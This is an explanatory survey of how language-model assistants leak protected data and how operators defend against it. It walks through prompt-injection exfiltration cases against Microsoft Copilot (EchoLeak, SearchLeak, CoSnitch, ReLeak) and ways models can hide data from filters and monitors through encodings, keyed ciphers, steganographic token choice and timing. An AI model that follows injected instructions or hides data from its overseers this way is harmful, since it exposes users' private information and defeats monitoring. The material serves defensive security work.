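A secret in a model's input can also affect its answers to unrelated requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused when asked for it directly. The researchers also made ordinary requests, such as for a list of numbers. They had trained small models to predict the secret from such answers, using secrets they had chosen themselves.

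The best attack recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from two of the models. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the whole number 82 percent of the time on the most vulnerable model, but two other models never leaked more than expected by chance. For eight-digit secrets, it got at most 41 percent of individual digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance. These are the best results from 18 types of request and several prediction methods. The attacker must also know how long the secret is.

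Fairoze and colleagues think models leak the protected number mainly because they avoid it. Suppose each answer lists 20 random numbers between 00 and 99 but never the secret one. After 20 answers, about one other number would still be missing on average, and after 40, the secret would almost certainly be the only one missing. Real models don't choose numbers at random, so the attack needs a trained predictor. The explanation fits the difference between models that leaked and models that did not, since those that avoided the number more tended to leak more, but it does not explain the ranking among the models that leaked.

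If they are right, telling a model more forcefully to keep a number secret can backfire. On one model, accuracy per digit rose from 5 percent with a short instruction to 64 percent with a long, emphatic one. In Sahu and colleagues' study, stricter system prompts usually made reformatting requests less successful, so wording that protects against those requests could make this leak worse. An output filter cannot detect this kind of leak by searching for the secret, because the clue is the secret's absence from the output.

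A secret word can instead leak through the themes of a text that never contains it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word and wrote short stories without using it. One model that had to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Stories from models with 12 billion or more parameters gave readers clues to the word, while those from models with 3 or 8 billion did not. Short jokes leaked almost nothing. For numbers, by contrast, Fairoze and colleagues found that lists leaked the most and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. An operator therefore cannot pick one type of task that is safe for every secret.

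Real records are harder to infer than random digits. Fairoze and colleagues used a predictor to tell from a model's routine answers whether a particular personal fact was in the model's input. It found 14 percent of the facts, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent. A language model that looked for explicit mentions found 8 percent at the same false-alarm rate. They tested only one invented user's profile, so this is early evidence of a modest effect.

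### Leakage over a whole conversation

Several studies have found that models disclose more in longer conversations. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, questioned agents repeatedly and found leaks that defences built for single messages did not prevent. Agents can also leak private information without an attacker. In *MAGPIE*, where agents collaborated in group chats of up to ten rounds, four models leaked it in 16 to 29 percent of cases even when nobody asked for it.

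Sharma and colleagues simulated conversations between two agents with different private memories, and found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. Their measure counts a disclosure anywhere in the conversation, so some increase is almost inevitable. A threefold rise over six times as many turns also means less leakage per turn. Agents that shared more of the information the task required also leaked more information the task didn't need. None of the seven models tested combined high usefulness with low leakage.

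Khaderi and colleagues separated the effect of remembering earlier messages from the effect of having more turns. All their conversations had ten turns, but the model received the full history in some and only the latest message in others. When the model also received passages from a search system, full history multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping one previous turn had nearly the same effect. The study tested older models on contact details memorised from their training data, so the factor may be quite different for a record in a current model's input. Clearing the history is impractical for Norvane, because its customers expect the bot to remember what they asked a moment ago.

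### Detectors that track a conversation

One of the SaTML teams suggested checking for the secret as a series of separate pieces, possibly spread over several replies. This is difficult with short secrets. If Norvane's filter looks for the eight digits of Ilse's account number in order but allows anything between them, it will find them by chance after an average of about 80 random digits. A conversation about meter readings could easily contain that many. If the filter required longer pieces, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss a visitor who asks for one digit at a time.

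Chauhan and Revankar's monitor estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals by comparing how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 false ones. It adds up these estimates and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10 bits. The monitor caught 90 percent of the 50 conversations with gradual leaks and wrongly blocked none, while three detectors that judged each turn separately caught between 0 and 12 percent.

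The result is promising but comes from a small test that the researchers built themselves. The estimate can also understate a leak, because with 16 false secrets it cannot exceed log₂ 17 (about 4.1 bits) per reply, even if the reply contains the whole secret. The monitor therefore needs to run alongside an ordinary output filter. The monitor also missed conversations that leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit, and an attacker can reset the total by starting a new conversation unless the operator stores it between conversations.

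In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) detect attacks from the questions rather than the replies. Their detector links each question to the most similar earlier one in the same session. Someone trying to extract a system prompt tends to rephrase the same request, which creates a large group of linked questions. A small trained model then checks whether the group looks like an attack. A separate classifier checks each question individually, starting with the first.

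Across four kinds of attack, the detector caught 91 to 100 percent of the hostile questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that upper rate, Norvane would get 34,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The group analysis starts only after 30 linked questions. That may be early enough to protect a long system prompt, but it is too late for a six-character secret that someone extracts in six replies. All the test questions were in English, and the researchers excluded attackers who work together through several accounts.

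Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, though for cyberattacks rather than data leaks. They split hacking tasks across accounts so each part looked like ordinary engineering, and a standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. It caught the split attacks about 30 percent earlier, with almost no delay for 99 percent of traffic, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

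Norvane has an easier way to link visitors, because its application can identify which record it fetched for each one. If twelve visitors who are not logged in ask about 14 Quay Lane in one day, a simple count of requests for that record will show the spike, whatever language they use and however harmless each reply looks.

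## Whether an output filter can ever be complete

A complete output filter would block every reply that lets a stranger learn Ilse's account number and pass every harmless one. Decoding Base64 or translating Finnish replies brings Norvane's filter closer to that goal. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that sees only the replies can never be complete.

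### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The model can rewrite data by any reversible rule it receives.
2. The recipient can undo the rewriting.
3. The filter cannot undo the rewriting, or tell the result from permitted text.

A code book can pair forbidden texts with permitted ones. For example, "Your next bill is due in May" could stand for "The account number at 14 Quay Lane is KV-4471-9026". A model that follows the code book sends the sentence about the bill, and a visitor with a copy of the book looks up the account number. A complete filter would have to block that sentence, and because a code book could use any permitted sentence, the filter would have to block them all. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a consistent filter must block either everything or nothing.

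The proof depends on what counts as a disclosure. If Norvane forbade only the exact string "KV-4471-9026", a simple pattern match would be a complete filter, though a visitor could still get the number spelled out in words. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of rule syntactic because it concerns only the characters. Their theorem covers semantic rules, which forbid a text in every form that the recipient can turn back into the original. Norvane needs a semantic rule because it wants to keep the visitor from learning the number in any form.

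A filter could instead try to work out in advance what a user's rewriting instructions will produce. The researchers assess this approach using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that rules out any general procedure for deciding what a program does from its code. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It is still a reason to expect difficulty, as the makers of virus scanners have found.

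### Whether the model will rewrite the data

Weak models are bad at this kind of rewriting. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decipher a new text. The best model got 45 percent right, and four of the five open chat models got less than 1 percent. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and working out a cipher from examples is harder than applying a rule the user has explained. Larger models were also better at altering their output to get past the filter that Zhang and colleagues tested. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, but a model that can run code can use a program to do the rewriting.

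Norvane could remove any code tool without losing much, since a customer-service bot rarely needs one. Choosing a weaker model would make the bot's answers worse for everyone.

Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this at the AI developer Anthropic, using attacks that scattered a question across a longer text and disguised the reply. One attack reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 to 32 percent, and another reduced it to 49 percent. This loss of accuracy gives some protection when an answer takes careful reasoning, but little when the model only has to copy something, such as an account number.

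A better objection is that the theorem assumes the model follows the attacker's instruction, whereas in practice an injection detector may stop the request or the model may refuse it. Fairoze and colleagues tested how much refusal helps, using a personal agent that held a nine-digit social security number. Neither of two commercial models disclosed the number when asked directly. But when the researchers used prompt injection to instruct each model to encode the number in a prearranged feature of its output, they recovered the whole number in about 74 percent of trials on one model and 41 percent on the other.

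A model that reliably refuses a direct request for sensitive data may still rewrite that data in another form when asked. Norvane could tell its bot to refuse requests for unusual formatting, and few customers would mind, but the same rule would ruin a writing or programming assistant.

### Whether the recipient can read it

In direct injection, the visitor chooses the rule and receives the reply, so the second premise nearly always holds. In indirect injection it often fails, because a coded reply goes to the user, who doesn't know the code, rather than the attacker.

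An operator can also use software to reword every reply before it is sent. This will usually destroy data hidden in the spacing or the exact choice of words, but it might also change a date or a tariff. It would not affect the sentence about the bill in May, because the code is in that sentence's meaning.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related limit for filters that edit prompts. Their proof relies on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden instruction. The result concerns prompts rather than replies, but it is a good reason not to rely on light rewording as a defence.

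### Whether the filter can recognise it

Norvane's filter can have access to the secret, an advantage the theorem doesn't seem to account for. It can compare every reply with Ilse's real number, both in plain form and in every encoding it supports. This works well against public encodings but fails when the encoding depends on a secret key.

Suppose the model adds the key 31850664 to Ilse's number, digit by digit and without carrying. The digits 44719026 become 75569680. With the right key, they could become any other eight-digit number. A filter without the key therefore cannot tell whether 75569680 is Ilse's number or an ordinary payment reference, even though it knows Ilse's number. It could check 75569680 against Norvane's list of issued references, but that requires knowing what the bot should write, and no such list exists for free text.

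Letting the filter see the whole conversation helps more. If the visitor explains the code to the model in the chat, the filter can read the explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters. It also does not cover monitors that examine the model's internal activity.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the benefit of judging each reply together with the request, using a system that blocks help with weapons. An older version judged requests and replies separately. Attackers had beaten it by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the reply looked innocent on its own. They found 13 serious bypasses of that version in 695,000 queries. The version that judged the two together had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two bypasses are too few for a precise comparison. The newer version needed about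 50 percent more computing power, but the operator set both to block the same small share of ordinary conversations.

However, the visitor and the model do not have to reveal their key in the chat. Glukhov and colleagues point out that standard cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key while others watch. Researchers reported that encrypted instructions can get past text scanners (Townsend, 2026, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*).

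A filter could reject whatever it cannot read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, includes an instruction to flag certain uses of ciphers without judging what they contain. This avoids the need to decode them, but strict filters affect some users much more than others. The classifiers in that study blocked an extra 3.4 percent of chemistry-related queries that the model itself had not refused. That figure covers blocks for any reason, so the cipher rule probably accounts for only part of it.

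### Data hidden in ordinary text

A filter that rejects unreadable text will miss hidden data that looks like an ordinary reply. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can exist whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Their theorem is stronger than Glukhov and colleagues' in one respect, because it covers filters that see the prompt as well as the reply and use more computing power than the model.

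The construction uses the randomness in a language model's output. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and software draws one at random. If four tokens are equally likely, the draw uses two random bits. Ball and colleagues replace those random bits with an encrypted message. Encrypted bits look random, so the altered model's replies look just like the original's. Someone who can run the same model can recover the bits from the text and decrypt them. Ilse's account number is about 36 bits, so a 36-token reply could carry it if each token carried one bit.

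The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning encrypted messages that are quick to create but take a known, long time to open. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also concerns harmful content, not stolen data. In the proof, opening the puzzle takes far longer than any efficient filter could run. An imaginary judge, representing the outside world, opens it and decides whether the reply was harmful. A thief has no such judge and would need a key or some other shortcut to read Ilse's number.

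The construction also requires control over the model's random draws. Prompt injection gives an attacker control over some of the model's input, but not over the software that picks each token. An injected model would have to imitate the method through its choice of words, which would probably leave traces.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) analyses such traces. Hiding a message in a text without changing the text's meaning makes the text more complex, so a language model should assign it a lower probability than usual. The paper cites an experiment in which hidden messages significantly raised the scores of a detector for AI-written text. This weakens the third premise for injected models, though a short reply contains little text to measure. If the same check were applied to human writing, an unusual style would cause false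 alarms.

Ball and colleagues call some of their constructed models contrived, but say cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered theoretical. This is a fair warning about models that someone has tampered with. For prompt injection against an ordinary model, the theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment in which Fairoze and colleagues obtained real digits from unmodified models.

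### The confinement problem

A defence can limit a leak without recognising it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. Norvane is in the customer's position, with the model as the untrusted program and the visitor as the outsider who would receive the data. Lampson wanted to prevent a confined program from leaking data no matter how it behaved. This goal suits a model that may follow an attacker's instructions.

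Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places such as files, where the program can leave data for its owner to collect. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for running the program. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how busy the program makes the computer.

The bill is much like Norvane's reply window, because the service cannot work without it. A dishonest program could hide data in the amount it charges. Lampson wrote that the customer can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" by restricting the form of the bill.

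Stopping the leak completely is harder. A program that never calls any other program cannot leak, but Lampson considered this impractical. The alternative, which he called masking, is for the customer to determine everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published price list, so the program cannot affect the amount. Norvane would do the same if ordinary software produced each reply using only information the visitor may see. Ilse's number could not leak then, but Norvane would lose most of the benefit of a language model.

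Lampson also suggested the easier option of accepting some leakage and limiting how much data the channel can carry. Metere applies this to language-model agents and argues that anyone who claims to have controlled a hidden channel should measure how much data still gets through. Measuring this leakage is difficult for free text, because nobody can list everything a model might write, but easy if the operator fixes the list of possible replies.

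### Replies from a fixed list

If a reply must be one of k fixed options, its content can carry at most log₂ k bits, because the recipient can distinguish only k cases, however the model chooses between them. With eight options, each reply carries at most three bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this bound to AI agents. Ordinary software converts whatever the model writes into one of the permitted outputs. This step can remove information about the secret but cannot add any. The bound therefore holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, and it requires no assumptions about encryption or computing power.

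Suppose a meter installer asks Norvane's bot whether a visit to 14 Quay Lane can go ahead. The installer isn't allowed to see the account notes, but the model has to read them to answer. Norvane lets it choose from eight replies, such as "Go ahead" and "Call the office first". An injected instruction could still make the model use its choice of reply as a code, and repeated questions could draw out more information. In total, n replies chosen from k options can disclose at most n × log₂ k bits. The table gives the smallest number of replies that could disclose Ilse's full account number, if nobody knew any of it beforehand.

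| Fixed options | Most bits per reply | Replies needed for the account number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 36 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 32 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 4 |

Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user can extract any text one bit at a time when a filter permits two replies. Only a filter that permits a single reply leaks nothing through the reply's content. Norvane could limit the leak to three bits per visit by allowing the installer one answer each time. Three bits are far too few to reveal an account number, but enough to reveal whether Ilse is behind on her bills.

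The operator has to count every option. If the software can also return an error message, there are nine options instead of eight, and the limit rises to 3.17 bits. A blank that the model can fill with any date in a year adds about 8.5 bits, and a blank for free text removes any useful limit. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates whose blanks ordinary software can fill. They correctly argue that an encrypted secret is very unlikely to match one of the templates by chance, but the choice of template can still carry data.

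A fixed list makes a chatbot much less useful, since it can't explain an unusual bill or answer an unexpected question. Glukhov and colleagues suggest building the list from past conversations, which would cover common requests but not rare ones. The trade-off between safety and usefulness that they proved in 2024 is mild only when honest users want to know something different from what the defence protects. A short list works well for the installer, who needs to know whether to visit and not what the notes contain, but it would work badly for a customer who wants to discuss them.

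### Timing

The bound covers only the content of a reply. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov defines timing channels as channels that transmit information by when something happens rather than what happens. If an injected instruction can make the bot answer after one of four distinguishable delays, each reply can carry two extra bits. Eight options and four delays make 32 combinations, so the limit rises from three bits to five.

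Norvane could close this route by sending every reply exactly ten seconds after the question, provided the model always finishes in time. Lampson proposed a similar measure, slowing a program down to hide its real behaviour, and warned that it could take substantial resources. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". But Lipner was concerned with programs sharing a computer. Customers who already wait several seconds for a chatbot might hardly notice a fixed delay, though an agent completing hundreds of steps would become very slow.

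### What incomplete filters can do

The impossibility theorems concern whether any disclosure can get through a filter, not how many do. They also assume someone is trying to hide the data. When the bot discloses an account number by accident, no one has agreed on a code for it, so the number is probably in a form that the filter recognises. A filter can catch most such accidents even if a skilled attacker could always get past it.

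Incomplete filters can also make attacks much harder. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four methods that got the older system to answer every target question in reasonable detail, after an average of 27 hours each. On the system that saw whole conversations, they found only one such method, after 100 hours. A later system added a check on the model's internal activity and sent only suspicious conversations for closer examination. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The later system flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic, which would be 500 of Norvane's million replies.

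Those attackers needed long, accurate answers to eight difficult questions, whereas a visitor to Norvane needs to extract ten characters only once. Filters therefore probably protect short secrets less than these results suggest. Norvane should still use a filter to catch accidental leaks and simple attacks, and should keep passwords and API keys out of the model's input.

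## Controlling where data can be sent

Norvane can keep passwords and API keys out of its chatbot's input, but an email assistant like Tomas's has to read both his private mail and mail from strangers to be useful. The operator can still control where the assistant may send data. This control does not depend on recognising the data, so it works equally well on a plain password, an encoded one and a Finnish translation.

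Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Tomas's assistant is much safer if any one of the three is missing. If it can't read private data, a stranger has nothing valuable to steal. If it reads no text from strangers, they can't give it instructions. If it can't send data to outsiders, a hostile email might still spoil Tomas's morning summary, but the stranger never sees the password. Each ability is useful on its own, and a company may add them months apart, so an assistant can end up with all three without anyone considering the combination.

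### Outgoing channels

An image is probably the simplest way to send data out. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains a password. When the browser tries to display the image, it sends that server the rest of the address, including the password, whether or not the image exists.

A link works in much the same way but usually needs a click. Some software opens links to show a preview or check for malware, which sends the data without the user doing anything.

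An assistant can send data through tools that create emails or calendar invitations. An operator who gives it "read-only" web access also gives it a way to send data, because requesting a page means sending its address.

An assistant that can run code may be able to contact a server directly. Operators usually run such code in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code can reach.

| Channel | What sends the request | Would a filter on replies see the data? |
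|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser, when it displays the reply | Only if the filter reads the image's address as well as the displayed text |
| Link | A click, or software that opens links | Only if the filter reads the link's address |
| Tool call | The application, on the model's command | No, unless it also inspects tool calls |
| Code | A program the model wrote | No, and the data may exist in its final form only while the program runs |

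### Data that never reaches the output filter

Suppose an injected instruction makes an assistant fetch a URL that contains a user's account number, and the assistant then replies with a harmless summary of something else. An output filter that checks only replies will find nothing wrong, even though the request has already sent the number to the web server.

Timing can cause the same problem with images. Many applications show a reply word by word as the model writes it. If the filter waits for the finished text, the browser may request the image before the filter has checked anything.

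Norvane could send every outgoing address through the filter too, but the data may be encoded. In Base64, Ilse's number becomes S1YtNDQ3MS05MDI2, which could pass for an image file name. A randomness score would not help much, because web addresses are full of tracking codes and session numbers that also look random. *CoSnitch* (2026), an account by the security company Varonis of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, gives two reasons for an attacker to encode stolen data: the result is safe to put in a web address, and it helps avoid filters that scan outgoing requests for passwords or API keys. Base64 makes text a third longer, so 2,000 characters of a web address can hold about 1,500 characters of someone's email.

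The decoding steps described earlier would recover data encoded in standard Base64. But an assistant that can run code could encrypt the data instead, so restricting where data can be sent is safer.

### Four cases from Microsoft's Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's email, chats and files. An attacker only needed to send one email, which the victim did not have to open. Copilot could then leak internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

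Reddy and Gujral's academic case study *EchoLeak* describes how the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot evaded both Microsoft's injection detector and the software that removes links from replies. The attack sent the data out in the address of an automatically loaded image, through a Microsoft service that the browser had permission to contact. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything.

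The SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (CVE-2026-42824) became public in June 2026. Once the victim clicked a link, it could expose login codes, email messages, meeting details and private organisational data (Taler, 2026). The attack combined three weaknesses and used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as a relay. The Next Web notes that it worked despite the enterprise version's extra guardrails. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though it scored only 6.5 out of 10 for severity because the victim had to click.

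Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies SearchLeak as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise special characters in a command. Ordinary software has well-known fixes for this, but as David C argued, a language model has no place to apply them. Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, and there appears to be no public report of a real attack using it.

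CoSnitch, from August 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Clicking a malicious link opened Copilot with the attacker's instructions already entered, and Copilot ran them immediately. It could then search any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account the victim had connected. In tests by Varonis, it retrieved whole emails containing passwords and password-reset links. Copilot sent data out by requesting a web page, supposedly to summarise the page.

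The main failure was the assumption that the user had started each request. Varonis found it partly by asking Copilot why instructions could not run on their own. Copilot's explanations revealed an undocumented feature that allowed them to. A separate flaw let hidden text on a web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they remained even after a password change. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on August 18, 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks.

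The most recent case is a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed on December 3 for the security company Cato Networks. All three begin with an unopened email, which Copilot retrieves when the user asks an ordinary work question. They could expose confidential emails, chats and files. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out:

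- Copilot put data in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server when the browser loaded the image.
- Copilot saved a document with data in a link, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file.
- Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server, although the sandbox was supposed to have no network access.

Microsoft's injection detector blocked none of these attacks. The sandbox failure is perhaps the most worrying, because customers could reasonably have relied on the restriction on outbound traffic, which Microsoft had documented (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed the sandbox on September 17, the document route on November 11 and the image route on November 15. Cato knows of no real-world attacks.

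Bing relayed data in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, which suggests that the earlier repair closed one path to Bing but didn't stop it from acting as a relay. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, eight months to repair CoSnitch, and between four and 16 weeks to repair the three ReLeak flaws. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't speed up the repairs.

The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. Varonis found that the outgoing requests in CoSnitch looked like Copilot's normal web traffic, so a victim's security tools would probably have missed them. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence, because the company runs the service and can search its records.

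### Lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations blocks every address that the operator has not approved. Suppose Tomas's assistant may contact only his employer's servers, at the invented address tomas-office.example. The check has several steps:

1. Software waits until the full address exists, including anything the model has added to it.
2. It extracts the server name from the address.
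3. It compares the whole name with the list. Searching for "tomas-office.example" anywhere in the address would wrongly allow tomas-office.example.thief.example, which belongs to someone else.
4. If the server redirects the request to another address, the software checks that one too.
5. It blocks the request if any of these checks fails.

The second step is difficult because the checker and the browser may parse an unusual address differently. The checker may then approve one server while the browser contacts another. Ptacek and Newsham found the same kind of mismatch between network monitors and the machines they protected.

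Every component that can make a request also needs the check. A list enforced only in the browser would not cover background software that opens a saved document, or a program running in the sandbox. ReLeak used both routes.

Approving whole servers is often too permissive, because many host pages that anyone can create. A stricter design lets the assistant open only complete addresses that existed before it read any private data. An address that a public search index recorded last month can't contain a password from this morning's email. The assistant could still open most public pages, but not links made for one person, such as a parcel-tracking page or an invitation to a document.

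### Automatic loading and confirmation

An application can also avoid loading images automatically. It can show a placeholder and request the image only when the user asks for it, or display only images that it stores itself. Most email summaries are nearly as useful without images, so this seems an easy choice.

An image request can still leak data when the operator's server fetches the image instead of the user's browser. This hides the user's IP address from the sender, but the attacker's server still receives the full URL, including the stolen data. In the ReLeak image attack, Microsoft's own service made the outside request.

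The application can ask the user to confirm each email or other tool call. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message, because a model following injected instructions might describe data theft as a routine reply. The message should show the actual recipient and the exact content. If any of the content is encoded, the application should refuse to send it, because the user can't judge it.

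People also get tired of confirming things. If Tomas approves 40 actions each working day, he makes about 10,000 decisions a year, and perhaps one of them matters. He will probably start clicking without reading long before the year ends. Confirmation works better if the application asks only about new recipients or unusually sensitive data, because he is more likely to pay attention to a rare question.

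### Least access

Least access means giving an assistant only the data and tools that its current task needs. An assistant writing a morning summary needs to read today's mail, but it doesn't need to see a password someone sent two years ago, send email or open web pages. With these limits, the stranger's instruction to find the old password would fail even if the model tried to follow it, because the assistant couldn't read the message containing it.

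Varonis recommends reviewing which apps are connected to Copilot and removing unnecessary ones. This limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent one. A connected mailbox usually contains years of messages, and the user has normally authorised access to all of them. The application can narrow this access for each task, for instance by limiting a summary task to messages from the last day.

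An operator can also split the work between two assistants, one that reads outside mail but has no access to private files, and another that can search private files but never reads text from outsiders. The split fails if the first assistant passes free text to the second, because that text could contain a hostile instruction. The first assistant could safely pass a date or a choice from a short list.

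### Labels that follow the data

Many tasks require an assistant to read both private data and outside text, and to send information. For example, Tomas might ask his assistant to find the date of the boiler inspection in his mail and send it to his colleague Priya. An application can attach a label to each piece of data and use the label to decide where the data may be sent. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

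*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a system called CaMeL. The system uses two language models with different privileges and handles Tomas's request as follows:

1. The first model sees Tomas's request but none of his mail. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts the inspection date, looks up Priya's address and sends her the date.
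2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs to extract the date, the second model reads the emails and returns an answer. This model has no tools and cannot change the program.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before any tool call, the software checks those labels against rules that the operator has written.

A stranger's email may still fool the second model into returning the wrong date, but the model couldn't add a step that sends a password to an outside address, because the program was complete before any model read the email.

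That alone is not enough. Suppose the program had to find Priya's address in an email instead of the contact list. A stranger could supply a false address, and the program would send the date there without any change to its steps. The labels prevent this. When the software combines two values, a and b, the result may go only to people who were allowed to read both:

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

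Suppose the rules allow an email's sender and recipients to read it.

| Value | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Inspection email | Inspection firm, Tomas, Priya |
| Old email with a password | IT department, Tomas |
| Stranger's email | Stranger, Tomas |
| Text based on the inspection email and the password email | Tomas |
| The password in Base64 | IT department, Tomas |

The inspection date can go to Priya, but not to the stranger's address. The last row matters most for sensitive-data detection. The encoded password keeps the label of the original, so the software blocks it without having to detect that it is a password or even that it is encoded. Translating data doesn't remove its label either.

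This depends on the software tracking which data went into each value. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads everything together, and any word it writes could depend on anything it has read. The software would have to give every later output the strictest label on anything the model has read so far, so after reading one confidential email, the assistant could hardly send anything to anyone.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called Fides. It can store a tool's result under a name and show the planning model only that name. The model can then tell the software to send the result to Priya. Because the model hasn't read the result, its later outputs keep a less restrictive label. Fides also records whether data comes from a trusted source and can stop untrusted data from influencing a risky action.

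### Measured security and lost usefulness

AgentDojo is a public set of realistic agent tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77 percent of them with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an agent without protection. An earlier version of CaMeL completed 67 percent. CaMeL also needed roughly 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens in the median case, so it costs more to run.

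CaMeL's guarantee covers any wording an attacker might use, which a low attack success rate does not. But it guarantees only that the software enforces the operator's rules. If a rule mistakenly lets anyone read the payroll file, CaMeL will let an assistant send it to anyone.

Operators can also expect CaMeL to have difficulty with requests whose steps depend on what an email contains, such as "do whatever Priya asks in her last message". To carry out such a request freely, an assistant would have to treat the email as a source of instructions, which the design prevents. Tomas would have to read Priya's message and make the request himself.

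Planning in advance reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, since they normally decide each step from what they have just seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted model plans the whole task beforehand, with branches for different situations. This preserved up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still push the agent into the wrong branch by changing what appeared on the screen, so the design needed further protection.

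These are test results, and the Copilot cases better show what happens in a large product. Microsoft already had an injection detector, link removal and a sandbox, yet researchers still reported three ways to get data out between late July and late August 2026. Faisal quotes the Cato researchers as saying that since EchoLeak "too little progress has been made". They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the three ReLeak attacks support their view. The attacks are weaker evidence about CaMeL or Fides, which restrict data before it reaches a channel. Still, either design would fail if its sandbox had an unknown connection to the internet.

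### What these defences leave open

A permitted destination can pass data on to someone else. Search engines, translation sites and link shorteners contact other addresses at a user's request, and a shared document can be open to the public. The operator therefore needs to know what each permitted service does with requests. Microsoft's experience with Bing suggests that this is difficult even for a company that owns the service. Permitting fewer services helps more than examining each request to them.

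The choice of a permitted address can also carry data, just as a choice among fixed replies can. Suppose an attacker publishes 16 harmless pages and waits until a public index lists them. An injected assistant sends four bits each time it opens one of them, so nine requests could disclose Ilse's whole account number, even though none of the addresses would contain any of its digits. The operator can limit the number of requests per task, or stop the assistant from opening any outside page after it has read private data.

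CaMeL has a related weakness. If a program requests a web page once for each unpaid bill in a private file, the site's owner can learn the number of bills by counting the requests. A stricter setting also labels actions that depend on private data, but then a larger number of harmless tasks need confirmation.

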